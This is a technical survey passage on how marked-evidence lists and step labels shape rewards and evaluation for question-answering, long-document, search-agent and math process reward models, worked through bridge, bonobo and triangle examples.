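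QASC is a set of about 10,000 science questions, each with one explanation that a person chose. An explanation combines two facts from a collection of about 17 million. For instance, uneven heating of air produces wind, and wind can produce electricity, so uneven heating can be a source of electricity. For *Learning to Explain* (2020), Jhamtani and Clark used software to assemble about ten candidate chains of two sentences for each question, and three annotators judged whether each chain supported the answer.

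The resulting dataset, eQASC, contains 98,780 chains for 9,980 questions. The annotators accepted 25,947 of them, an average of 2.6 per question. But *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) reports that only 76% of the questions had any valid chain, so the questions with at least one had about 3.4 on average. Some of these chains may be close paraphrases of each other, so the number of distinct chains is probably lower.

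This took almost 300,000 individual judgements, or about 11 for every valid chain. The software still found no valid chain for about a quarter of the questions, although a person had already found an explanation for each. The approach can add chains that an annotator wouldn't have thought of, but it can't show that the list is complete.

CiteVQA, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, takes a less laborious approach by separating necessary evidence from additional supporting evidence. It doesn't penalize a model for citing the additional evidence. This works when one passage is essential and another is helpful, but it doesn't fit the two harbour bridge passages, because either is enough on its own and so neither is necessary. FEVER can represent this case because it allows separate evidence sets for the same claim.

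Liu and colleagues' main measure partly avoids this problem. It accepts a correct answer if the model cites enough of the necessary evidence or if a judge model rates the cited evidence as highly relevant. They also trained a model with a reward in which a judge model assesses the regions the model cites, without comparing them with the marked regions. The share of answers passing their main measure rose from 22.4% to 33.8%. A different judge model graded the final results, so the gain is less likely to come from the model learning what the training judge rates highly.

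Another option is to choose questions with only one route to the answer. *MuSiQue* (2021) joins simpler questions so that the answer to one becomes part of the next, then selects those that seem to require every step. This makes the marked evidence a better standard for those questions. However, the dataset also has fewer questions that a model could answer from other valid evidence, so it is less useful for testing whether training discourages models from using such evidence.

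### Equivalent evidence, shortcuts and memory

A model can give the right answer without the marked evidence in at least three ways. It may use equivalent evidence, take a shortcut or remember the answer from its training. Only the first provides a valid justification, but a scorer that checks only the answer and the listed evidence will treat all three alike.

Two changes to the question about the bonobo would help to tell them apart.

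| How the model reaches "pygmy chimpanzee" | After adding paragraphs about other animals | After removing all the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Another passage says that the reserve protects pygmy chimpanzees | Still right | Cannot answer |
| It picks the only paragraph about an animal | Likely to be wrong | Cannot answer |
| It remembers the answer | Still right | Still right |

Real models are less tidy, since they can combine these methods, and extra paragraphs may confuse a model that was reading properly.

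Min and colleagues tried something close to the first change. They trained a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information from two. It scored 67.08, close to the best systems of the time. When they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones more likely to mislead it, its score fell to 46.84. After retraining with paragraphs chosen this way, it scored 60.10. Some of that recovery is legitimate, because many of the questions need only one paragraph, but Min and colleagues concluded that the new paragraphs still left too many shortcuts.

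Whether a shortcut counts as a mistake is debatable. If one of ten paragraphs is guaranteed to contain the answer, a model asked about an animal can reasonably choose the only paragraph about one, as a sensible person taking a test would. But this inference depends on how the ten paragraphs were chosen, and it fails when the model has to search all of Wikipedia. Developers usually train models to work on documents outside the training set, so they have a good reason not to reward the shortcut.

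The Kaiser Ventures question is harder to classify. A reader can answer it correctly by looking up the company's founder, without using the other paragraphs, so this seems to be a valid route. But it doesn't involve checking the question's description of the founder as the father of modern American shipbuilding. If that description were false, only a reader who checked the second paragraph would notice. The shorter route is therefore equivalent only if the task is to name the founder without checking the question's description.

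People also disagree about how much background knowledge a justification may use. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when it was paired with a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two nationalities. Many people would say that the sentence refutes the claim, and under a looser rule it would have been valid evidence.

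A fact that an AI agent remembers can be true, but nobody can check it from the answer, and it may be out of date. Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, examined 1,350 searches by five AI agents and traced which results contributed to each answer. They treat remembered facts as a problem only when the agent uses them without confirming them through a search. An agent that remembers an answer and then finds a source for it still has equivalent evidence.

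Sang and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of marked passages, so it doesn't penalize an agent for using a source that no annotator found. But it assumes that certain patterns of search are better, such as a single focused chain when each step depends on the last, so it could still give a low score to an unusual but sound search. When the researchers reviewed correct answers with low scores, they found that some agents had searched more than necessary and others had relied on unverified memories that happened to be right.

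Requiring evidence doesn't prevent a model from answering from memory, because the model can make the evidence up. In 2023, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which had no access to a search engine, to check claims and provide evidence. One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of a person's daily vitamin K and 112% of their vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly judged the claim to be supported, but it cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that did not exist. The vitamin A figure in the made-up statement was 338%, about three times the one in the claim.

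## Long-document models rewarded for choosing the marked passages

The gaps in FEVER's evidence lists mattered mainly when researchers graded finished systems. In 2026 several groups used lists of marked passages in the reward for training language models to answer questions about documents as long as a short book. A gap in such a list can change what the model learns to look for. LongRLVR, the source of the overlap reward in the harbour bridge example, is the most direct case.

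### Why outcome rewards give little help with finding passages

In LongRLVR, Chen and colleagues split each document into 64 numbered passages and had the model list the ones it needed before answering. When they trained with an outcome reward alone, the share of marked passages it listed soon stopped rising, and its accuracy on the training questions levelled off too.

Their explanation concerns questions that need several passages at once. Suppose a question needs four, and the model lists each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Listing one of the four changes the outcome only if the other three are already on the list, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that the learning signal for a passage, meaning how fast the expected reward rises as training makes the passage more likely to be listed, is at most

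p(1 − p) × d × Pr(E)

where p is the probability of listing the passage, d is the most it can add to the expected outcome reward, and E is the event that the rest of the list makes the passage useful. With d = 1, the signal in this example is 0.09 × 0.001, or 0.00009. A separate reward of 1 for each marked passage would add 0.09, because that reward does not depend on finding the other three.

The proof relies on an assumption that leaves out alternative routes. If Z is the set of passages the model lists and G is the set of marked ones, the expected outcome reward is

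μ + f(Z ∩ G)

where μ is a constant and f depends only on which marked passages are on the list. If only passage A is marked, listing passage B is worth exactly as much as listing nothing. The paper's concession about "alternative supporting evidence" comes just before this formula, but any success of that kind can only be part of μ, which stays the same whichever unmarked passages the model lists. The mathematics therefore cannot show any benefit from learning to find B.

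The argument for an overlap reward is also weakest where one passage is enough. If either A or B answers the question, listing A helps unless B is already listed. Pr(E) is then 0.9 instead of 0.001, so the outcome reward gives a usable signal without any marked passages.

### What the overlap reward does to a different route

The full reward is

r + ηF + (1 − η) × r × F

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, F is the overlap score that weights recall more heavily than precision, and η is 0.1. As in the bridge example, a correct answer earns 2.0 with exactly the marked passages and 1.0 with only unmarked ones, while a wrong answer with all the marked passages earns 0.1.

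Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct, three using marked passages and one using unmarked ones. Their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the attempt using unmarked passages gets an advantage of about −1.73. Under an outcome reward, all four would receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group. Suppose instead that the attempt using unmarked passages is the only correct one, and the other three list every marked passage but answer wrongly. The rewards are then 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the correct attempt's advantage is about +1.73, the same as under an outcome reward.

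Whether training encourages the model to use unmarked passages depends on how hard it finds the question. Chen and colleagues sampled eight attempts at a time. When one attempt succeeds with unmarked passages, its advantage is positive if at most three of the other seven succeed with the marked ones, and negative if four or more do.

Chen and colleagues left out questions that the model could already answer well, because this improved the results. It also removes many of the groups in which an alternative passage would be penalized at the start of training. But the remaining questions get easier as the model improves, and the penalty then becomes more common.

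Changing η would not help, because it affects only the reward for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 + F whatever η is. If η were 1, a wrong answer with all the marked passages would earn 1.0, as much as a correct answer from unmarked evidence. If η were 0, wrong answers would earn nothing, as in HaPRL. Both settings did worse than η = 0.1 in the paper's tests.

A model may also lose reward for skipping a marked passage that it didn't need. One of the paper's training examples asks why the Mehrikans, a people in J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, died out even though they had defeated a European fleet. The list contains four passages, but the paper's explanation of the example uses only three, which cover the cause of the war, its outcome, and the climate and diseases that shrank the population. The fourth mentions "frightful climatic changes", which another passage describes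 in more detail. A model that answered correctly from the other three would have an F of about 0.79 and earn 1.79. If every other attempt in the group earned 2.0, training would discourage this one as strongly as if it had used no marked passages.

### Large gains, with passages marked by a language model

Qwen3-235B-A22B, the language model that marked LongRLVR's passages, read a cluster of passages on related subjects, wrote questions and answers, and listed the passages each answer needed. The same model then rated the results, and Chen and colleagues kept the best question for each document if it scored at least 9 out of 10. This produced 46,000 examples from books, scientific papers and computer code.

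The model that wrote the questions saw one cluster at a time, so it could not mark evidence elsewhere in the document. A chronology and a chapter on transport could easily fall into different clusters. In the bridge example, the human annotator missed passage B by stopping early. This procedure could miss the same passage because it was in a cluster the model was not shown when writing the question.

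The table gives accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents.

| Model | Before training (%) | Outcome reward (%) | LongRLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |

The outcome reward barely improved the two Qwen models, but the larger one scored 6.7 points higher with LongRLVR than with the outcome reward. The benchmark grades only the answers, so the models could not have gained these points just by producing lists that looked right.

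When Chen and colleagues rewarded the 7B model only for its choice of passages, however, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly and then declined. The model remained good at finding marked passages, but it was not rewarded for using them to answer correctly.

The researchers did not run a control with wrong marks. In the closest experiment, they trained the 7B model on the lowest-rated candidate questions instead of the highest-rated ones. Its score fell from 38.6% to 34.8%, still above the 32.4% it reached with an outcome reward. But the ratings also covered the clarity of the question and the correctness of the answer, so either of those could have caused the drop. Training with lists of passages marked for other questions would better test how much the marks themselves contributed. The researchers also did not remove the marked passages from test documents to see whether the trained models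 could still answer from other evidence.

### Rewarding support for the answer

An answer-support reward avoids the need to match a list. It measures how much the chosen evidence raises the probability of the correct answer, whoever marked that evidence. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, calculate this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, whose weights stay fixed. Let L(E) be the average negative logarithm of the probability that this scoring model assigns to each word or word-piece of the correct answer, given the question and evidence E. L is low when the correct answer looks likely. The value of the evidence is

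V(E) = (L(no evidence) − L(E)) / L(no evidence)

A value of 0 means the evidence did not help, and 1 means it made the correct answer certain. Misleading evidence has a negative value.

The next table applies this to the bridge question, using invented probabilities, and compares the result with LongRLVR's overlap score when only passage A is marked.

| Evidence chosen | Probability of "yes" | Overlap score F | Support value V |
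|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage A | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Passage B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Passage B goes from worthless to nearly as good as A, although nobody marked it.

MAVEN uses this value to reward individual actions. The model keeps a memory of evidence, to which it can add a passage, from which it can drop one, and in which it can link two passages by explaining how they support the answer together. The reward for adding a passage is

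0.6 × immediate gain + 0.4 × hindsight credit

The immediate gain is the change in V when the model adds the passage, limited to between −0.3 and 0.3. The hindsight credit is how far V would fall if the passage were missing from the final memory. The hindsight credit matters when two passages are useful only together, because the first one the model finds may not raise V until it finds the other.

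The formula gives little reward for corroboration. In the bridge example, a model that adds A and then B receives only about 0.03 for adding B. It receives nothing for linking them, because the link reward is positive only when two passages are worth more together than separately. Training with this formula would strongly encourage a model to find either passage but do little to encourage checking one against the other.

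In Gao and Marttinen's comparison on LongBench v2, Qwen2.5-14B scored 38.8% when trained with an outcome reward alone, 40.1% with an overlap reward added, and 43.5% with MAVEN. The pattern was the same for the other two models they trained, where MAVEN beat the combined reward by 3.6 and 4.2 points.

These results do not show that measuring support is better than measuring overlap, because MAVEN also introduced the editable memory. The memory format alone probably wasn't responsible for the difference, since a version that used the same actions with the overlap reward scored 40.3%. But MAVEN also rewards each action separately, whereas the overlap reward scored only the final list. When Gao and Marttinen calculated MAVEN's rewards from the final memory alone, MAVEN did substantially worse. A fairer comparison would reward each addition and removal according to its effect on overlap.

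The training questions gave MAVEN few chances to benefit from accepting alternative evidence. Gao and Marttinen discarded any question for which a single marked passage provided more than 80% of the full marked set's support. They would have discarded a question if both bridge passages had been marked. They also discarded artificial distracting passages that contained the correct answer. MAVEN's advantage therefore probably came mostly from something else, such as the feedback on each step.

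The method also relied on marks during the initial fine-tuning, because the model that wrote its 2,000 example searches was shown which passages were marked. The later reward did not use the marks.

Gao and Marttinen's overlap reward produced a gain of only 1.3 points, compared with 6.7 in LongRLVR. The two studies used different versions of the 14B model, and Gao and Marttinen trained on 9,000 questions instead of 46,000 and gave precision and recall equal weight. The benefit of rewarding overlap evidently depends a good deal on such choices.

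### Where answer support can mislead

An answer-support reward needs the correct answer, so Gao and Marttinen recommend it mainly for tasks whose answers someone can verify. It would be hard to apply to an open-ended report with many acceptable conclusions. It also cannot correct a wrong answer in the training data. Some FEVER claims are wrongly labelled "not enough information", and the reward would penalise a model for finding evidence that settled them.

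The values also depend on the scoring model. If it fails to infer from trams crossing a bridge that the bridge was open, passage B will get a low value even though it is good evidence. Replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen2.5-7B as the scoring model changed the 14B model's LongBench v2 score only from 43.5% to 43.7%, which suggests that the choice between those two matters little. But they come from the same family and may miss the same inferences.

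Small differences in the scorer's confidence can become large differences in advantage during training, because MAVEN compares all the additions made across a group of attempts. Suppose seven attempts add only passage A and one adds only passage B. With the probabilities in the table, the reward is about 0.55 for A and 0.52 for B, yet B's advantage is about −1.32, even after MAVEN halves it, as it does for every addition. If the group also contains two additions of irrelevant passages that earn zero, B's advantage becomes about +0.19. A model searching a long document will usually pick up some irrelevant passages, at least early on, so this problem should be milder than it is with an overlap reward.

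A passage can also make the answer more probable without justifying it. In the HotpotQA question about the reserve in Congo, a passage stating that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee would probably make "pygmy chimpanzee" more likely, even without evidence that the reserve protected bonobos. An overlap reward would at least give less credit for an incomplete list. Removing distractors that contain the answer makes this mistake rarer in training, but real documents often mention the answer in irrelevant places.

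Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *OASES* that a fixed scoring model may become unreliable as the model it is training changes how it searches. They also warn that training the scoring model to assign high probability to correct answers can teach it those answers before the search has found enough evidence.

Their alternative is to have the model under training try to answer the question after every search. If R is the score of its attempted answer, each search earns an amount proportional to

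R(after the search) − R(before the search)

A search gets credit if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, regardless of which source it found. The same model learns both to search and to answer from what it has found so far, so its judgement changes along with its searches.

This method still needs the correct answer, and it has its own problem with lucky guesses. If the model happens to answer "yes" to the bridge question before searching, finding passage B cannot improve its score. Zhang and colleagues also train the model on its attempts to answer before any search, so it could memorise some of the training answers. Searching would then no longer improve its score on those questions.

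### Rewards for repeating the document's words

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies its overlap reward to the wording of the model's reasoning instead of a list of passages. Fang and colleagues had noticed that models copy long stretches of a document into their reasoning, and that heavy copying usually accompanies wrong answers. On long arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55% to 64% right when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied text. At higher copying rates, its accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero.

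Their reward, GEAR, is

correctness + 0.1 × K − 0.3 × D

K is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appear in the marked passages (a token is a word or part of one). D is the share that appear only in the rest of the document. Quoting an unmarked passage therefore lowers the reward, even if the passage is good evidence. If a fifth of the reasoning repeats passage A, the reward rises by 0.02, but if a fifth repeats passage B, it falls by 0.06. In a group of correct attempts that otherwise earn the same reward, this difference is enough for training to discourage the one that quotes B.

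A model can avoid the penalty by paraphrasing B. The reward may therefore discourage models from quoting unmarked evidence more than from using it. That would make their reasoning harder to check against the document.

Of the 3,200 training problems, 2,000 were puzzles of two kinds, generated by software that recorded the relevant passages as it wrote each one. For each of the other 1,200, Fang and colleagues picked one to three short passages at random from a real document and had a language model write a question about them. They kept the question if a model could reach the same answer from those passages alone. This shows that the marked passages are enough to answer the question, but no step checks whether the rest of the document also contains the answer.

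The table shows how each part of the reward affected Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over four benchmarks with documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.5 |
| With the bonus for repeating marked text | 73.4 |
| With the penalty for repeating other text | 72.0 |
| With both (GEAR) | 81.3 |

The bonus alone made all three models in the study less accurate. Fang and colleagues think it encouraged copying from the whole document. That explanation doesn't fit the formula very well, because K is a share of the reasoning, so copying irrelevant text would usually lower it. Repeating the marked text would raise K, and on one benchmark the bonus doubled the length of a larger model's reasoning, from 2,808 tokens to 5,727, which is consistent with such repetition. In LongRLVR, by contrast, listing a passage twice doesn't raise the score.

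Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, reward quotations without using any marks. A fixed Qwen3-4B model measures how predictable each quotation is on its own and how predictable it becomes given the question and the document. The reward is

1 − L(quotation, given question and document) / L(quotation alone)

with L defined as in MAVEN, but for the words of the quotation instead of the answer. The model would earn a similar reward for quoting passage A or passage B exactly.

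The model would also earn some reward for quoting an irrelevant passage, because any text becomes easier to predict when the scoring model can see it in the document. In one of the paper's examples, a relevant sentence scored 0.91 and an irrelevant but unsurprising one scored 0.38. Yu and colleagues then tested irrelevant sentences that were hard to guess, such as those with rare names or exact figures. The relevant sentence scored higher every time, by an average of 0.25 to 0.40, presumably because the question makes a relevant quotation easier to predict than an irrelevant one. The reward can therefore rank quotations by relevance, but it doesn't measure whether they support the correct answer.

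On LongBench v2, an 8B model trained with LongR reached 36.23% accuracy, compared with 31.81% when it was trained with an outcome reward and the same instructions to quote. The gain was largest on the longest documents, where accuracy rose from 29.63% to 39.12%. So a reward can considerably improve how a model uses long documents without anyone marking the evidence. This makes it harder to attribute all of LongRLVR's gain to its marks, although the two studies trained different models on different data.

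### Search agents credited for what they find

An agent that searches Wikipedia or the web can draw on many more sources than a model reading one document, so a fixed list of passages would be an even worse guide. Two methods from 2026 therefore reward an agent for the connections or facts it finds.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoKG*, generate questions from a knowledge graph, which records people, places and other entities along with the relations between them. Each question comes from a chain of linked Wikipedia articles. An obvious reward would compare the agent's search with that chain, but Li and colleagues never use the chain to award credit for the search. Instead, a language model extracts the sequence of entities that the agent went through, and software checks how well the current graph supports each link. The reward is

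r × (1 + 0.2 × S)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the support score for the whole path. As in HaPRL, a wrong answer earns nothing, however good the search looks.

Another route can get the full bonus if the graph covers it. But S is a geometric mean, so one unsupported link lowers it sharply. If a path has three links with support of 0.9 each, its score is 0.9 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.18. If the graph has almost no record of one link, so that its support is only 0.01, the score drops to about 0.2 and the reward to 1.04, although the link may be true.

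The graph grows during training, which ought to reduce this problem. When an answer is correct and S is already above a threshold, software adds the evidence the agent found to the graph, so later searches can get credit for it. But a search that depends on a missing link may not reach the threshold, and then the link stays missing. The graph therefore gains new paths made of existing links more easily than it gains new kinds of links.

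Adding the path reward and a reward for generating questions of suitable difficulty raised a 7B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 1.1 points. Li and colleagues did not test the two rewards separately, so the path reward's own contribution is unknown.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives each training question a list of facts the agent should establish. A judge model reads what the agent found on the web and identifies the first source that supports each fact. If the list has K facts, the search that found that source receives a reward of 1/K, whichever website the source came from.

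How much freedom this gives the agent depends on the wording of the facts. Either passage would count if the bridge question came with "the bridge was open by 1935", but passage B would earn no reward if the fact were "the bridge opened in March 1932". The list in EG-GRPO is likely to resemble the second version because it comes from the chain of facts that software used to write the question.

One of the paper's example questions asks which journal published a writer's research containing the word "polyphony". The research is about the literature of a continent, which the question describes as one visited by a concert tour that ended in the year a film about a US president was released. The list has seven facts, including that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012 and that the film *Lincoln* came out that year. An agent could search directly for research on African literature with "polyphony"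 in the title, find the article and name the journal. It would get credit for the three facts about the writer's research but not for the four about the tour and the film. As with the Kaiser Ventures question, it is debatable whether this is a valid alternative or a shortcut, because the agent would not have checked that the tour fits the description.

Agents often seem to answer correctly without finding most of the listed facts. Luo and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 320 training questions. The median correct attempt found only 41.97% of the facts the question was supposed to require, compared with 26.29% for the median wrong one. They plausibly take the difference as evidence that finding the facts leads to success. Some agents may have remembered the answer or taken shortcuts, and the judge may have overlooked some support, so the figure does not show how many used other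 valid evidence.

The training combines credit for finding facts with credit for the answer:

advantage = answer advantage + 0.5 × search-step advantage

If half of the eight attempts at a question are correct, each correct one has an answer advantage of +1. Training would discourage a step in such an attempt only if its search-step advantage were below −2. If all eight are correct, the answer advantage is zero, so training discourages any step that earns less credit than comparable steps.

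A 4B agent averaged 27.3% across five benchmarks with no credit for search steps, 32.3% when that credit had a weight of 0.5, and 29.7% when the weight was 1. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on collecting individual facts interferes with putting together an answer. Penalties for correct searches that missed the listed facts could also have contributed. Comparing how often the agents succeeded through such searches at each weight would help distinguish the two explanations.

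## Mathematics models trained on step-by-step labels

The search agents in EG-GRPO earned credit only for facts that software had listed before the search began. In mathematics, the model usually writes a solution first, and a person then judges each step.

Suppose a question asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. One solution uses Heron's formula, which requires only the three sides and half the perimeter, 21. Another uses a perpendicular of length 12 drawn to the side of length 14, which splits that side into lengths of 5 and 9. Both solutions give an area of 84. A reward for resembling the Heron solution would score the second one lower, but an annotator who judges the steps themselves has no reason to mark them wrong.

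### What annotators count as a mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A step contained a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. A detour was therefore acceptable if everything in it was true. The researchers labelled 1,560 solutions, treating every step before the first major mistake as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

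Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A step was neutral if it was reasonable in context, correct and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the answer. Every other step was negative. When scoring, they counted neutral steps as positive, though counting them as negative changed their main result by less than a point.

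The requirement that a step be easy to check could affect how annotators label alternative solutions. An annotator who followed it strictly would reject a correct step that contained a page of algebra, so a solver could take any route but would have to write it out in small steps.

Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the final answer but withheld the reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the reference solution, and an early trial suggests that this influenced them somewhat. Annotators in that trial were asked to rewrite each mistaken step, and their corrections often stayed too close to the reference, even when the model had been following a different, valid approach, so the researchers stopped asking for corrections. Annotators who only have to find a mistake may be less affected, but nobody repeated the labelling without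 the reference to check.

### What the labels added

In Uesato's study, the imitation-trained model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Weighting its answers by a PRM's scores, instead of taking the most common one, reduced the rate of wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with a faulty step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%.

Most of this improvement did not require step labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right reached 14.8% and 4.4%. Its judgements of steps agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer-based labels it had trained on. In simple arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn much about steps from answers alone. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

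Step labels made more difference in Lightman's study. For each of 500 test problems, the PRM picked the attempt it scored highest out of 1,860, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for majority voting. Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to label them. The smaller models trained on step labels also did better than those trained on answers.

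One of Lightman's examples suggests that a PRM can recognise an uncommon route to a solution. Simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° takes a long, unobvious series of identities. The model generating solutions succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so about two of the 1,860 attempts would have been right, yet the PRM ranked a valid solution first. The researchers picked this example because it was impressive, so it doesn't show how well a PRM usually performs.

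### Labels made by matching a reference solution

Human labels are expensive, and one way to automate them goes back to using a reference solution. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026) have a language model compare a solution with the reference and label all its steps in a single pass. For each step, the labelling model writes an explanation, lists the relevant reference steps and sentences from the question, names any error, and marks the step correct or incorrect. One step can match several reference steps, or several steps can together match one, so a solution doesn't lose credit just for dividing the work differently.

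Rizvi and colleagues say the method works "without penalizing alternate but valid solution paths". Their instructions to the labelling model, in the extended version of *SPARE* (2025), are less clear. A step is incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" with respect to the reference and the question. Read literally, this means the perpendicular would be incorrect when the reference uses Heron's formula. But the instructions also tell the model to check an unmatched step against the question, and they define the error "no step match" as a step that neither matches the reference nor follows from the question. On that reading, the perpendicular would be acceptable.

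In the paper's worked example, the labelling model marks an unmatched step correct, but that step only restates something general about the problem and doesn't begin another method. Rizvi and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would give the labelling model pairs of valid solutions, one that follows the reference and one that doesn't, and compare the labels.

The resulting PRMs were lenient. On three sets of problems, they accepted between 82% and 92% of fully correct solutions but found the first error in only 3% to 16% of flawed ones. The labelling model can also fail to use the reference when it should. In one of the paper's examples, it accepted a claim that the sixth decimal digit of 6/7 is 0, although the reference gave the digits as 857142.

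Gains in accuracy were small. On 500 MATH problems, weighting the votes by the PRM's scores gave 24.1% accuracy, compared with 23.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 23.4% for plain voting. The largest gain was two percentage points, on a spatial reasoning task. The main advantage was that labelling a solution took less than half as much text as it did with the Monte Carlo method.

### Labels made by trying to finish the solution

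Monte Carlo labeling of a step requires only the problem's correct final answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that a language model continues the solution several times from that step, and software counts how many continuations reach the correct answer. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. A hard label can mark the step correct if at least one succeeds.

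This calculation doesn't compare steps with a reference solution, but it favors methods that the continuing model is good at. Suppose the model is good at using Heron's formula and bad at finding the length of a perpendicular. The table gives invented success rates and the labels that would result from eight continuations.

| Step | Valid? | Success rate of one continuation | Average soft label | Chance of a "correct" hard label |
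|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use Heron's formula" | Yes | 80% | 0.80 | Almost 100% |
| "Drop a perpendicular onto the side of length 14" | Yes | 10% | 0.10 | 57% |
| "Half the perimeter is 22" | No | 30% | 0.30 | 94% |

The false statement gets better labels than the perpendicular because the continuing model sometimes corrects the error. A stronger continuing model would complete more of the valid routes, but it would also recover from more false steps. On a problem like the tan 100° one, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, eight continuations from a valid opening step would probably all fail.

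*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives examples of both mistakes by a PRM trained on such labels. The PRM gave a low score to the correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and a high score to the false claim that 481 is prime (481 = 13 × 37).

### Errors in both directions

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, measures how much the source of the labels matters. It tests PRMs on ProcessBench, where a PRM must find the first faulty step in a solution or accept the whole solution. The table shows results on olympiad problems. The first four PRMs started from the same 7B model, and the second and third were also trained on the same solutions.

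| Labels used to train the PRM | Sound solutions accepted (%) | First errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 87.3 | 35.7 |
| Another language model's judgement | 97.1 | 24.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 41.3 | 12.7 |
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 93.8 | 7.4 |
| Monte Carlo and language model in agreement | 85.5 | 55.7 |

The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels accepted 91.2% of sound solutions to grade-school problems but rejected more than half of those to harder problems. This fits the idea that Monte Carlo labeling penalizes steps from which the continuing model can't finish the solution, which happens more often on hard problems. The acceptance rate of the PRM trained on human labels fell much less, from 95.3% to 87.3%.

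The PRM in the Math-Shepherd row accepted nearly all the sound solutions, but it also missed almost every error. Its high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that it was any better at recognising unusual routes.

For the last row, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. In an earlier trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data. It greatly improved error detection, but it could exclude examples of valid alternative routes. If the language model accepts the perpendicular but every continuation fails, the filter discards the solution, so the PRM doesn't learn that the route is wrong but also gets no example showing that it is right.

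Monte Carlo labels also make a PRM poor at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer. In olympiad solutions with a right answer but bad reasoning, the PRM trained on human labels found the faulty step 31.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd and 48.4% for the one trained on the filtered data. How often right answers come with bad reasoning depends on the problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such cases were extremely rare on 500 MATH problems, based on Gemini-2.5-Pro's comparison with correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions and found flaws in a substantial share, which grew as the problems got harder.

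Rizvi and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own hand labels. They found that SPARE, which matches steps to a reference solution, rejected fewer valid steps than Monte Carlo labelling, which relies on a model to finish the solution. Among valid steps that matched one reference step, Monte Carlo labelling rejected about a third and SPARE rejected 16%. Among valid steps that merged or divided the work differently, Monte Carlo labelling rejected 49% and SPARE 19%. However, SPARE accepted about twice as many invalid steps as Monte Carlo labelling did. The hand-labelled sample was small, with 56 solutions to MATH problems and 30 to grade-school problems.

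### Fewer wrong steps accepted, more valid steps rejected

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) worry more about PRMs that accept plausible but incorrect steps. On the PRMBench benchmark, the Qwen team's PRM accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. Part of the reason may be that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM can do well in training by approving most steps.

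The PRISM training method gives a process reward model (PRM) two possible next steps for the same partial solution and trains it to score the better one higher. Human labels provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as the worse choice, which brought the total to about 220,000. They acknowledge that the later step may be correct. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before doing the simplification.

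This teaches a PRM to penalise steps that skip work. In the triangle problem, "the area is 84" could become a negative example right after the first step, although it is true and a good mathematician might see it immediately. The researchers then removed pairs in which the existing PRM preferred the step labelled worse, so they may have discarded the strongest cases of this kind.

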